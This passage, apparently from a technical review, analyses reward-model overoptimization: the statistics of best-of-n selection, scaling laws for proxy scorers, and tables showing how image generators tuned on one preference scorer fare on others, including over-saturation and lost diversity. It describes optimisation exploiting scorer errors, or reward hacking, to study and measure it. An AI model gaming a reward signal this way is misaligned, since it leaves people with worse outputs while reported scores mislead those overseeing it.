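An output gets a high $T$ partly because it is good and partly because the scorer's error happens to favor it. A fraction $r$ of that favorable error also appears in the grading score, where it is counted as quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula for $Q$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

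### Best-of-16, worked through

Suppose both variances are 1 and we keep the output with the highest $T$ out of 16. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. $T$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the selected output's $T$ is on average about 2.50 above the mean. Half of $T$'s variance comes from quality, so $Q$ rises by an average of 1.25. The gain on $G$ depends on $r$.

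| Error correlation $r$ | Gain on $T$ | Gain on $G$ | Gain on $Q$ | Real share of the gain on $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |

At $r = 0$, the grading scorer is as noisy as the training scorer, but it measures the right gain on average because its errors did not affect the selection. Independence can matter more than accuracy. If we drop the equal-variance assumption, a grader with four times the error variance and $r = 0$ still measures the correct gain of 1.25 on average, while one with a quarter of the error variance and $r = 0.6$ measures 1.62.

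The case $r = 1$ is the same as grading with the training scorer. Half of the measured gain is real here because the errors vary as much as quality does. If the error variance were a quarter of the quality variance, 80 percent of the gain would be real even at $r = 1$, so circular evaluation overstates the gain only modestly when the scorer is very accurate.

In this model, the real share doesn't depend on how many outputs the developer generates, but the absolute overstatement grows with that number. At $r = 0.6$, $G$ overstates the gain by 0.75 for best-of-16 and by about 1.38 for best-of-1,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general bound for when the same scorer selects and grades the outputs. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overstatement from best-of-$n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

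Selection takes place among outputs for the same prompt, so the relevant variances and $r$ are those within a prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite a best-of-4 test on 5,000 chatbot prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much better at choosing among responses to one prompt than it was. The correlations between scorers in the previous section are not estimates of $r$ either, because they mix shared quality with shared error.

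### The gap between two scores

When the gain is 2.50 on $T$ and 2.00 on $G$, and $r = 0.6$, the training scorer overstates the gain by 1.25. The 0.50 difference between the scorers is only the 40 percent of that error that they don't share, so treating it as the full inflation would be an underestimate.

Scores alone cannot separate quality from a shared error, as Afrin and Shihab also prove, so the same pair of gains could come from a larger rise in quality. Suppose quality has a variance of 1.6, the errors have a variance of 0.4, and $r$ is zero. $T$ and $G$ still have variances of 2 and a covariance of 1.6, so no statistic computed from the scores would differ. But quality now rises by 2.00, and the entire gain measured by the grading scorer is real.

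*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this comparison on real human preference data. The researchers split the data in half, trained a scorer on each half, then tuned language models on one scorer and graded them with the other. The tuning became gradually less robust at higher scores, and larger scorers held up better. The researchers called the experiments inconclusive because both scorers might fail in the same way.

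*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that the two scores also diverge under best-of-n. With standard scorers trained on SHP, a dataset of preferences drawn from Reddit votes, they began to diverge at about four responses. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, they diverged only at larger $n$. If the errors are positively correlated, gaps like these give only a minimum for the inflation.

### What the Gaussian model leaves out

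In the Gaussian model, quality always rises with the training score, only more slowly, but in practice it can fall. The model assumes that errors have the same spread and correlation everywhere, whereas training moves the generator towards outputs unlike those on which developers fitted the scorers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covers, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

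*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of a base system. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base system's level. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. Optimising for speed broke this correlation and made commutes worse. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in language-model tuning.

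Their correlation is between a proxy and the truth, whereas $r$ is between two scorers' errors, but $r$ can change for the same reason. Suppose each extra step of colour saturation lowers an image's quality by 0.5 and adds 1 point to both scorers' errors. Both scores then rise by 0.5 per step while quality falls by 0.5. If saturation hardly varied in the images used to estimate $r$, the estimate could be close to zero even though both errors rise together when training increases saturation. If training instead exploited a fault in the training scorer alone, the errors would become less correlated, and the grading scorer would help detect the problem.

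A scorer's average accuracy is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its highest scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built an artificial proxy that equalled true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. If the faulty region is the top 5 percent, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses (best-of-16) selects from that region 56 percent of the time, and best-of-50 does so 92 percent of the time. With about 50 or more responses, a selection rule that favoured the top scores less strongly earned roughly 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

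Raising an image generator's guidance scale can expose a shared error without any training. Under classifier-free guidance, the generator predicts the noise in an image with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Stronger guidance makes the image match the prompt more closely but eventually over-saturates the image. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" increased the HPSv2 score from 31.45 to 32.60 (on a scale 100 times that of the opening case), while the picture got worse. Over a set of Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward and CLIPScore also rose with guidance, but PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not rise steadily.

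The same researchers then designed a guidance method to exploit this. Its images scored higher on HPSv2 than those from ordinary guidance at scale 5.5 for 67 percent of 3,200 prompts. They calculated that the method acted like ordinary guidance at a scale of about 8.3, and its win rate against ordinary guidance at that scale was 47 percent. Scorer error does not account for all of the 20-point drop, since stronger guidance does improve the match to the prompt. The claim that the images got worse rests on sample pictures, not on ratings.

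The same fault appears in training. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a training run with HPSv2 as the reward, in which the score kept rising after the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. Scores from a separate grading model could have risen too if it shared HPSv2's bias towards saturation.

### Measuring drift

To find out when quality turns down, researchers need to measure drift. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the penalty term in the reinforcement-learning objective. For a tuned model $\pi$ and the original $\pi_{\text{init}}$, it is

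$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

To estimate this quantity, researchers sample many outputs from the tuned model, calculate how many times more probable each one is under the tuned model than under the original, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With several prompts, they average over those too. The result is zero if the models are identical and $\log 10$, or 2.30, if every output the tuned model produces is ten times as probable as before.

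For best-of-n, the divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.84 for best-of-16, 5.91 for best-of-1,000 and about 10 for best-of-60,000, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model even with a huge number of samples.

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a model can drift far without any change in quality or score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

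### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of quality against drift, using language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

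The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero for the original model, two curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

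With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. Best-of-16, at $d = 1.35$, gives a gain of 0.99. Most of the gain comes early, and the rest requires many more samples and brings the model closer to the point where quality declines.

The Gaussian model accounts for the first term of the best-of-n curve, which is linear in $d$, because the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and so does any fixed share of it. The model leaves out the $-\beta d^2$ term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the proxy failing on unfamiliar outputs. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly linearly with $d$, so a developer who graded with the training scorer would have seen steady progress throughout.

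The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested up to $n = 60{,}000$, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though this result may be sensitive to training settings.

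*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reproduces the rise and fall under best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern in some of their runs, using a gold scorer trained on human preferences and small proxies trained on its labels. They also give a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too broad, because the curve can turn twice if true reward falls, rises and falls again as the proxy score increases. The theorem does hold in the common case where the proxy is reliable up to some score and misleading above it.

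### How far the gold scorer can stand in for people

An example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold scorer is an imperfect stand-in. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 showed ordinary overoptimization, selecting an answer about a tornado that the proxy scored much higher and the gold scorer much lower, at −0.34. But best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which the gold scorer rated 0.55, higher than the sponge.

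The gold scorer and the proxies were also related, because they all used the GPT-3 architecture and the proxies learned from the gold scorer's labels. If the gold scorer overrates long answers, proxies trained on its labels learn to do the same, and the experiment counts the resulting length as quality. The curves therefore measure only the error that a proxy adds to the gold scorer's own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlation between scorers might keep the results from transferring to real settings. I think the shared bias hides some of the decline, but nobody can tell how large it is from the gold scores alone.

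*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold scorer and proxies that all come from the Qwen3 family, and it lists shared preferences as a possible source of part of the measured advantage. It proposes comparing the gold scorer with the untuned model it came from, on responses from early and late in training. If the two agree more on the late responses, the gold scorer may be reverting to its original preferences.

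Choosing a gold scorer from another family doesn't guarantee a reliable measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out scorers from different families as proxies for quality. The scorers' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the measured loss of quality therefore depended on which scorer they used.

Human ratings give some direct evidence that the relationship is curved. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) takes 1,600 summaries that people had already rated and gives slightly more weight to those that a scorer rates highly. Adding a second-order term to the predicted human gain cut the average error by 27.1 percent for a reward model and 24.5 percent for a prompted judge. The shift in weight was small and produced no new summaries, so the study does not test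 whether quality eventually collapses.

### What the 2026 reanalysis changes

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

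$K$ limits the gain however good the scorer is. If the quality of the original model's outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no tuned model within $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16 with $\sigma = 1$, this limit is 1.92. Best-of-16 would gain 1.77 with a perfect scorer, and it gains 1.25 with the noisy training scorer in the worked example.

The number of comparisons, $M$, limits the gain because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean, so drifting further cannot raise the gain beyond that. The argument depends on the qualities of different responses being unrelated, but a real scorer generalises from one response to similar ones. The theory is therefore only a rough guide to real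 scorers, and much of the evidence has to come from experiments.

For those experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer built on Llama and trained Qwen3 proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies.

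More data therefore improves results slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The amount of drift worth allowing grows with $\log M$, so a developer who tunes harder without collecting more comparisons soon stops seeing improvement. Gao and colleagues' curves still matter because the new limits level off and don't predict how far quality falls after the peak.

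The reanalysis also weakens the objection that the 2022 results depend on a shared pretrained network, because the pattern also appears when the gold scorer and proxies come from different model families. But the proxies still learned from the gold scorer's labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work. More labels from the same gold scorer would not correct its mistakes. A proxy with unlimited labels would come to match the gold scorer, errors included, so their errors relative to human judgement would have a correlation of 1.

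## What other scorers report when an image model is trained on one

Image researchers seldom have a gold scorer, but they have half a dozen public ones. They can train copies of the same generator on different scorers and then grade each copy with every scorer. The results go in a train-by-grade table, with one row per training scorer and one column per grading scorer.

Saini and colleagues, who ran the experiment in the opening case, published one of the fullest comparisons of how different scorers rate a model trained on one of them. They tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of four scorers (PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and CLIPScore) for 100 updates. The scores below are for images generated with a guidance scale of 4.5, as in the opening case.

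| Trained on | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 22.35 | 0.280 | 0.83 | 0.283 | 2.72 | 0.325 |
| PickScore | 23.70 (100%) | 0.319 (62%) | 1.32 (72%) | 0.291 (25%) | 7.15 | 0.144 |
| HPSv2.1 | 22.94 (44%) | 0.343 (100%) | 1.29 (68%) | 0.285 (6%) | 7.37 | 0.148 |
| ImageReward | 22.41 (4%) | 0.311 (49%) | 1.51 (100%) | 0.284 (3%) | 5.53 | 0.142 |
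| CLIPScore | 22.58 (17%) | 0.298 (29%) | 1.27 (65%) | 0.315 (100%) | 5.44 | 0.186 |

Diversity is the average visual difference between images made from the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

### How to read the table

Each scorer has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column. In the PickScore column, training on PickScore adds 1.35 points, the circular result against which the column's other gains are compared. Training on HPSv2.1 adds 0.59 points, or 44 percent as much. In the HPSv2.1 column, training on PickScore yields 62 percent of the gain from training on HPSv2.1 itself. These percentages measure transfer and don't depend on a scorer's units or zero point.

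Some of the changes are too small to interpret. Training on ImageReward raises PickScore by 0.06, while the 95 percent interval for the untuned model's mean runs from 22.15 to 22.54. The comparison is slightly more precise than that interval suggests, because every model started from the same noise for a given prompt, but each row comes from a single training run. Training on HPSv2.1 raises CLIPScore by 0.002 and training on ImageReward raises it by 0.001, both close to rounding error.

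Low transfer can mean that the two scorers measure different things. For instance, a generator could make much prettier pictures without matching its prompts any better, and its CLIPScore would not rise. Low transfer can also mean that the PickScore gain used for comparison is inflated. The 1.35 points include whatever the generator gained by exploiting PickScore's mistakes, and that part of the gain should not carry over to other scorers.

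ImageReward is a poor guide to which training scorer worked best. The three models trained on other scorers get 1.27, 1.29 and 1.32 on ImageReward, although they differ clearly on PickScore and HPSv2.1. A paper that used ImageReward as its only held-out scorer would report a sizeable gain for all three.

### A weak starting point raises transfer

Saini and colleagues also graded their models at a guidance scale of 1, which switches guidance off. The untuned generator scores much lower there, with a PickScore of 20.58 and an ImageReward of −0.52. Transfer from HPSv2.1 training to PickScore rises from 44 to 72 percent, while transfer in the other direction hardly changes, at 61 percent.

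Much of this gain is available without training. Turning guidance up from 1 to 4.5 raises the untuned generator's PickScore by 1.77, about half of what PickScore training adds at guidance 1. It also raises HPSv2.1, HPSv3, ImageReward and CLIPScore. Training that starts from guidance 1 partly makes up for the missing guidance, which will raise the scores from nearly any scorer.

Transfer is lower on a stronger generator, Z-Image-Turbo, which starts with a PickScore of 22.86 and an HPSv2.1 score of 0.295. Training it on HPSv2.1 produced 33 percent of the PickScore gain, and training it on PickScore produced 32 percent of the HPSv2.1 gain. The model and sampler also differ, so the starting point may not be the only reason. But a transfer figure means little unless the paper also reports how good the generator was before training.

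### Why transfer fits two explanations

As the previous section showed, scores alone can't tell a rise in quality from a shared error. Its Gaussian model gives an idea of how wide the range is for the 0.039 points that PickScore training adds to HPSv2.1. Let each scorer have a variance of 1, with a share $q$ from true quality and the rest from error, and let the errors have correlation $r$. With equal optimisation effort,

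$$\text{transfer} = q + r(1-q).$$

A transfer of 62 percent fits $q = 0.62$ and $r = 0$, in which case the whole held-out gain is real. It fits equally well with $q = 0.31$ and $r = 0.45$, in which case half of the gain is real, or with $q = 0$ and $r = 0.62$, which would mean the images are no better.

The formula gives the same transfer in both directions, but in practice training on PickScore yields 72 percent of the ImageReward gain, while training on ImageReward yields 4 percent of the PickScore gain. Optimisation may get further with some scorers than with others, so the formula can't be used to estimate $q$.

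There is some evidence for real improvement. ImageReward starts from BLIP and the others from CLIP, so the 65 to 72 percent in its column can't come from a shared backbone. Saini and colleagues also ran GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and their model trained on PickScore scored 0.74. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.63 for the untuned generator. But on a test of rendering text, the tuned model scored 0.53 and the untuned one 0.59. If the two papers' set-ups are comparable, PickScore training made the generator better at depicting objects as prompted and slightly worse at rendering text.

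Several scorers may also share a tendency to overrate colour and texture, in which case their scores would all rise together when tuning increases either. Saini and colleagues note that many of their tuned images are more saturated, which they attribute to the reward. Images from the PickScore model also had 34 percent more power at fine spatial scales than the untuned model's, which roughly means more visible texture.

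### The same scorers on an older generator

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a smaller table in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 prompts about common animals, using TailorPO, a version of DPO that ranks half-finished images. Their HPSv2 scores are on a scale 100 times that of the first table.

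| Trained on | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 20.20 | 27.51 | 0.65 | 5.79 |
| PickScore | 20.68 | 27.71 | 0.83 | 5.94 |
| HPSv2 | 20.04 | 28.03 | 0.92 | 5.45 |
| ImageReward | 20.21 | 28.01 | 1.26 | 6.01 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 20.34 | 27.63 | 1.04 | 6.96 |

Training on HPSv2 lowered PickScore here, from 20.20 to 20.04, and also lowered the aesthetic score. Training the newer generator on HPSv2.1, by contrast, had raised PickScore. Whether training on one scorer raises another therefore depends on the generator, the prompts and the training method, as well as on the two scorers.

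Training on ImageReward produced almost the same HPSv2 score as training on HPSv2 itself, 28.01 against 28.03. That is a transfer of 96 percent between scorers with different backbones, but the HPSv2-trained model it is measured against scored low. That model used a variant of TailorPO that adds gradient guidance, and the plain version reached 28.37 when trained on HPSv2. Measured against 28.37, transfer is 58 percent. Transfer from other training scorers will look high if the comparison model is poorly optimised.

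Ren and colleagues conclude that their method improved the generator's overall ability to make high-quality images. Most scores in the table rise, but an error shared by related scorers would also produce that rise. The HPSv2 row is an exception that needs explaining.

### Nine scorers and an outside grader

Shen and colleagues used nine scorers for both training and grading, and GPT-4 only for grading. For each prompt and masked picture, an inpainting model filled the gap 16 times, and the results the scorer rated highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO. They repeated this for each scorer on two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with the same training settings. As a control, they also trained on randomly chosen pairs. The table gives some of their results on BrushBench, one of two test sets.

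| Trained on pairs from | BrushNet: PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | GPT-4 | FLUX.1 Fill: PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 22.13 | 27.51 | 5.75 | 79.4 | 22.33 | 27.48 | 6.06 | 83.9 |
| Random choice | 22.13 | 27.50 | 5.74 | 79.2 | 22.33 | 27.48 | 6.06 | 83.5 |
| PickScore | 22.25 | 27.32 | 5.75 | 82.7 | 22.34 | 27.53 | 6.11 | 84.2 |
| HPSv2 | 22.14 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 79.9 | 22.36 | 27.61 | 6.18 | 84.7 |
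| HPSv3 | 22.18 | 27.76 | 6.01 | 80.6 | 22.34 | 27.53 | 6.11 | 84.6 |
| ImageReward | 22.15 | 27.67 | 5.91 | 80.3 | 22.34 | 27.52 | 6.08 | 84.2 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 22.22 | 27.59 | 5.92 | 81.6 | 22.34 | 27.52 | 6.08 | 84.0 |

GPT-4 gave each result a mark out of 100, with 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for matching the prompt. On 500 pairs that volunteers had also compared, it agreed with their choice 86 percent of the time, against 82 percent for HPSv2 and 80 percent for PickScore. GPT-4 is a somewhat better judge than these scorers and comes from a different developer, but its marks are still far from a definitive measure of quality.

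On BrushNet, GPT-4's ratings did not match the learned scorers'. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv3 score from 5.75 to 5.98, 87 percent of the gain from training on HPSv3 itself, but raised GPT-4's score by only half a point. Training on PickScore raised GPT-4's score the most, by 3.3 points, but lowered the HPSv2 score below that of the untuned model. Someone choosing a model by its HPSv2 and HPSv3 scores would therefore have rejected the one GPT-4 rated highest.

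On FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 training gave the best result in all four columns, including GPT-4's. The advantage is small, given that training on random pairs alone moved GPT-4's score by 0.4 points. HPSv2 training raised HPSv3 scores on both generators, but it got the best score from GPT-4, the outside grader, only on FLUX.1 Fill. Shen and colleagues thought HPSv2's biases suited FLUX.1 Fill, the plainer of the two generators.

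The HPS family's shared prompts and developers seem to matter here. In three of the four combinations of generator and test set, training on HPSv2 raised HPSv3 more than training on HPSv3 did. Saini and colleagues found something similar in their experiments without guidance, which included training on HPSv3. Training on HPSv2.1 raised HPSv3 by 89 percent as much as training on HPSv3 itself, compared with 67 percent for PickScore. The family had no advantage in the reverse direction. Training on HPSv3 raised HPSv2.1 by 63 percent as much as training on HPSv2.1 itself, about the same as training on ImageReward or PickScore. HPSv2's choices may also be easier for a generator to learn, so shared error may not explain the whole pattern.

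### Scorers that failed their own test

Shen and colleagues reason that a reliable scorer should give high marks to a model trained on that scorer's choices. Three of the nine scorers did not: CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt, and Perception Encoder is a newer network for matching images with text. Training FLUX.1 Fill on CLIPScore's choices, for example, lowered its CLIPScore on BrushBench from 26.244 to 26.233. Shen and colleagues judged the three unreliable as graders and left them out of their later experiments.

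That judgement looks too harsh. The loss of 0.011 is about as small as the effect of training on random pairs, which took the score to 26.239. CLIPScore also passed the test on BrushNet, where training on its choices raised its score on both test sets. Training with these settings hardly changed FLUX.1 Fill, so it was probably too weak for these three scorers to have a clear effect.

More fundamentally, the test checks whether a generator can learn a scorer's preferences, but provides little evidence about whether those preferences are good. The LAION aesthetic predictor would pass easily. Saini and colleagues trained a generator on it for 200 updates and raised its score from 5.16 to 9.66, while PickScore fell from 20.62 to 18.43 and CLIPScore from 0.239 to 0.099. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so training did not penalize the generator for ignoring it. A train-by-grade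 table detects this kind of failure well because the other scorers do not share the error.

### Training curves on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues tracked several scorers throughout training, not just at the start and end. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro on one reward at a time, in runs of about 3,000 steps. Janus-Pro generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

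Training the 1-billion-parameter model with HPSv2 as the reward raised its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered two measures of prompt accuracy, one from an object detector and one from a model that judges whether image and prompt match. Training on either prompt measure had roughly the opposite effect, raising prompt accuracy and lowering human-preference and aesthetic scores. The curves for HPSv2 stop at step 1,200 because the scores collapsed shortly afterwards.

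PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise steadily under any of the rewards. PickScore's result is the most informative, because PickScore has the same CLIP backbone as HPSv2. If a shared backbone were enough to produce transfer, PickScore should have risen along with HPSv2.

In a separate evaluation on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, GPT-4o scored the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

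| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

For the small model, all three scores rose, including consistency, even though prompt accuracy had fallen in the training curves. Both results can be true because the prompts and graders were different. On another benchmark, graded by two fine-tuned judges, the small model's score for matching the prompt barely changed, from 0.506 before training to 0.507 after.

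For the large model, aesthetic quality rose while consistency and realism fell. This again suggests that the results depend on the starting model. Training on almost any sensible scorer will reduce a weak generator's many faults, but a stronger generator has fewer to fix, so more of the effect may come from the scorer's peculiarities. This is still a hypothesis because there was only one run of each size.

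### Held-out scores rise early and stall or fall late

Short training runs tend to look reassuring. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used it to tune that same generator for 150 steps. PickScore, which they held out of training as a "golden" metric, rose together with the training score. They interpret this as no obvious sign of reward hacking in the early iterations, but warn that longer optimisation can add spurious objects or shift the style.

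Saini and colleagues extended a small PickScore run to 200 updates and graded it without guidance.

| Updates | PickScore (training) | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.262 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.265 | 0.252 |
| 150 | 23.65 | 3.31 | 0.99 | 0.266 | 0.240 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.270 | 0.238 |

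No held-out preference score fell in this run, but HPSv3 rose much less for each point of PickScore gained as training continued. The ratio was about 3.8 points of HPSv3 per point of PickScore during the first 50 updates and about 0.65 over the next 150. In a second PickScore run of the same length, HPSv3 peaked at update 60 while PickScore kept climbing. In the HPSv2.1 run, HPSv3 fell between updates 100 and 200 while HPSv2.1 rose, so a problem can eventually show up even in the scores of a model from the same family as the training scorer.

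Comparing scores only before and after training can hide such a fall. The four models without guidance all finished above the untuned generator on every held-out preference score, but in three of the four runs, at least one of those scores had dropped from its peak by more than its margin of error. In the run trained on ImageReward, the drop began after the training score had reached 1.17, and training continued until that score reached 1.51.

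A held-out score is also an unreliable guide to when quality peaks, because an error it shares with the training scorer can keep it rising after that point. Shen and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave the HPSv2 runs more training data and more candidates per prompt. Scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore kept improving, while GPT-4's marks fell markedly in the later stages. A developer who waited for the held-out scores to fall would have stopped training too late by GPT-4's standard.

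A score can also stall for harmless reasons. HPSv3's score may barely rise once an image has no obvious faults, or the generator may have reached the limit of what it can draw. But if the training score keeps rising after several other scores have levelled off, the later gains lack the supporting evidence that the early ones had.

### Lost diversity

In the 200-update run, ImageReward rose from −0.49 to 1.04 while diversity fell from 0.568 to 0.238, a loss of 58 percent. Most of the loss came in the first 50 updates, which also look best on every scorer.

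Part of this fall is due to the setting. Guidance makes a generator's images more alike, and the untuned model with guidance has a diversity of only 0.321 on the same prompts, with an ImageReward of 0.87. The tuned model's diversity is about a quarter lower than that more realistic baseline. In the table that opens this section's comparison, though, both the untuned and tuned models use guidance, and diversity still falls by 43 to 56 percent.

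Passaro and colleagues explain that a preference scorer cannot detect when a generator returns nearly the same picture for every random seed, because the scorer rates one image at a time. Suppose a generator draws five different dogs for one prompt, with scores of 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25, for a mean of 23. After tuning, it draws the fourth dog five times. The mean rises to 24, although none of the new images is better than the best of the old ones.

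In mathematical terms, the mean score is linear in the generator's distribution $p$, whereas diversity depends on pairs of images:

$$\text{mean score} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[s(x)], \qquad \text{diversity} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x' \sim p}\big[1 - z(x)^\top z(x')\big].$$

Here $z(x)$ is a vector of length 1 that represents how image $x$ looks, and $x$ and $x'$ are two independent images for the same prompt. Always producing the top-scoring image gives the highest mean score, so optimising the mean without restraint pushes the generator towards a single picture. Adding more single-image scorers to the grading panel doesn't help, because the average of their scores is also linear in $p$.

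The usual measures of drift can also miss the loss of diversity. Saini and colleagues compared their PickScore model with one tuned by Flow-GRPO. Both models' images were the same average distance from the untuned model's, 0.313 on DreamSim, but their diversity was 0.144 and 0.202 respectively.

The problem also occurs when models are trained on scorers that aren't learned from preferences. Passaro and colleagues examined models tuned on GenEval's object checks and found that existing methods had reduced diversity from 0.302 to between 0.095 and 0.184. They then added a reward for keeping outputs as spread out as the original generator's. At the same GenEval score of 0.96, this raised diversity by up to 29 percent, from 0.174 to 0.225, while the preference scores from ImageReward and PickScore barely changed.

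Some loss of diversity may be worthwhile. If a third of the untuned model's images are botched, a generator that stops making them will produce a narrower range. Someone who wants only one picture may not mind, but an illustrator who asks for twenty options will. The mean score is the same for both users, and Saini and colleagues point out that few papers on tuning image generators report diversity.

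## What human raters say about image models tuned on scorers

Other scorers can show how widely a gain transfers, but only human raters can show whether people like the new images more. In five studies, raters clearly preferred some tuned models to the originals, barely preferred others, and preferred the originals in a few cases. The size of the scorer gain poorly predicted which result occurred.

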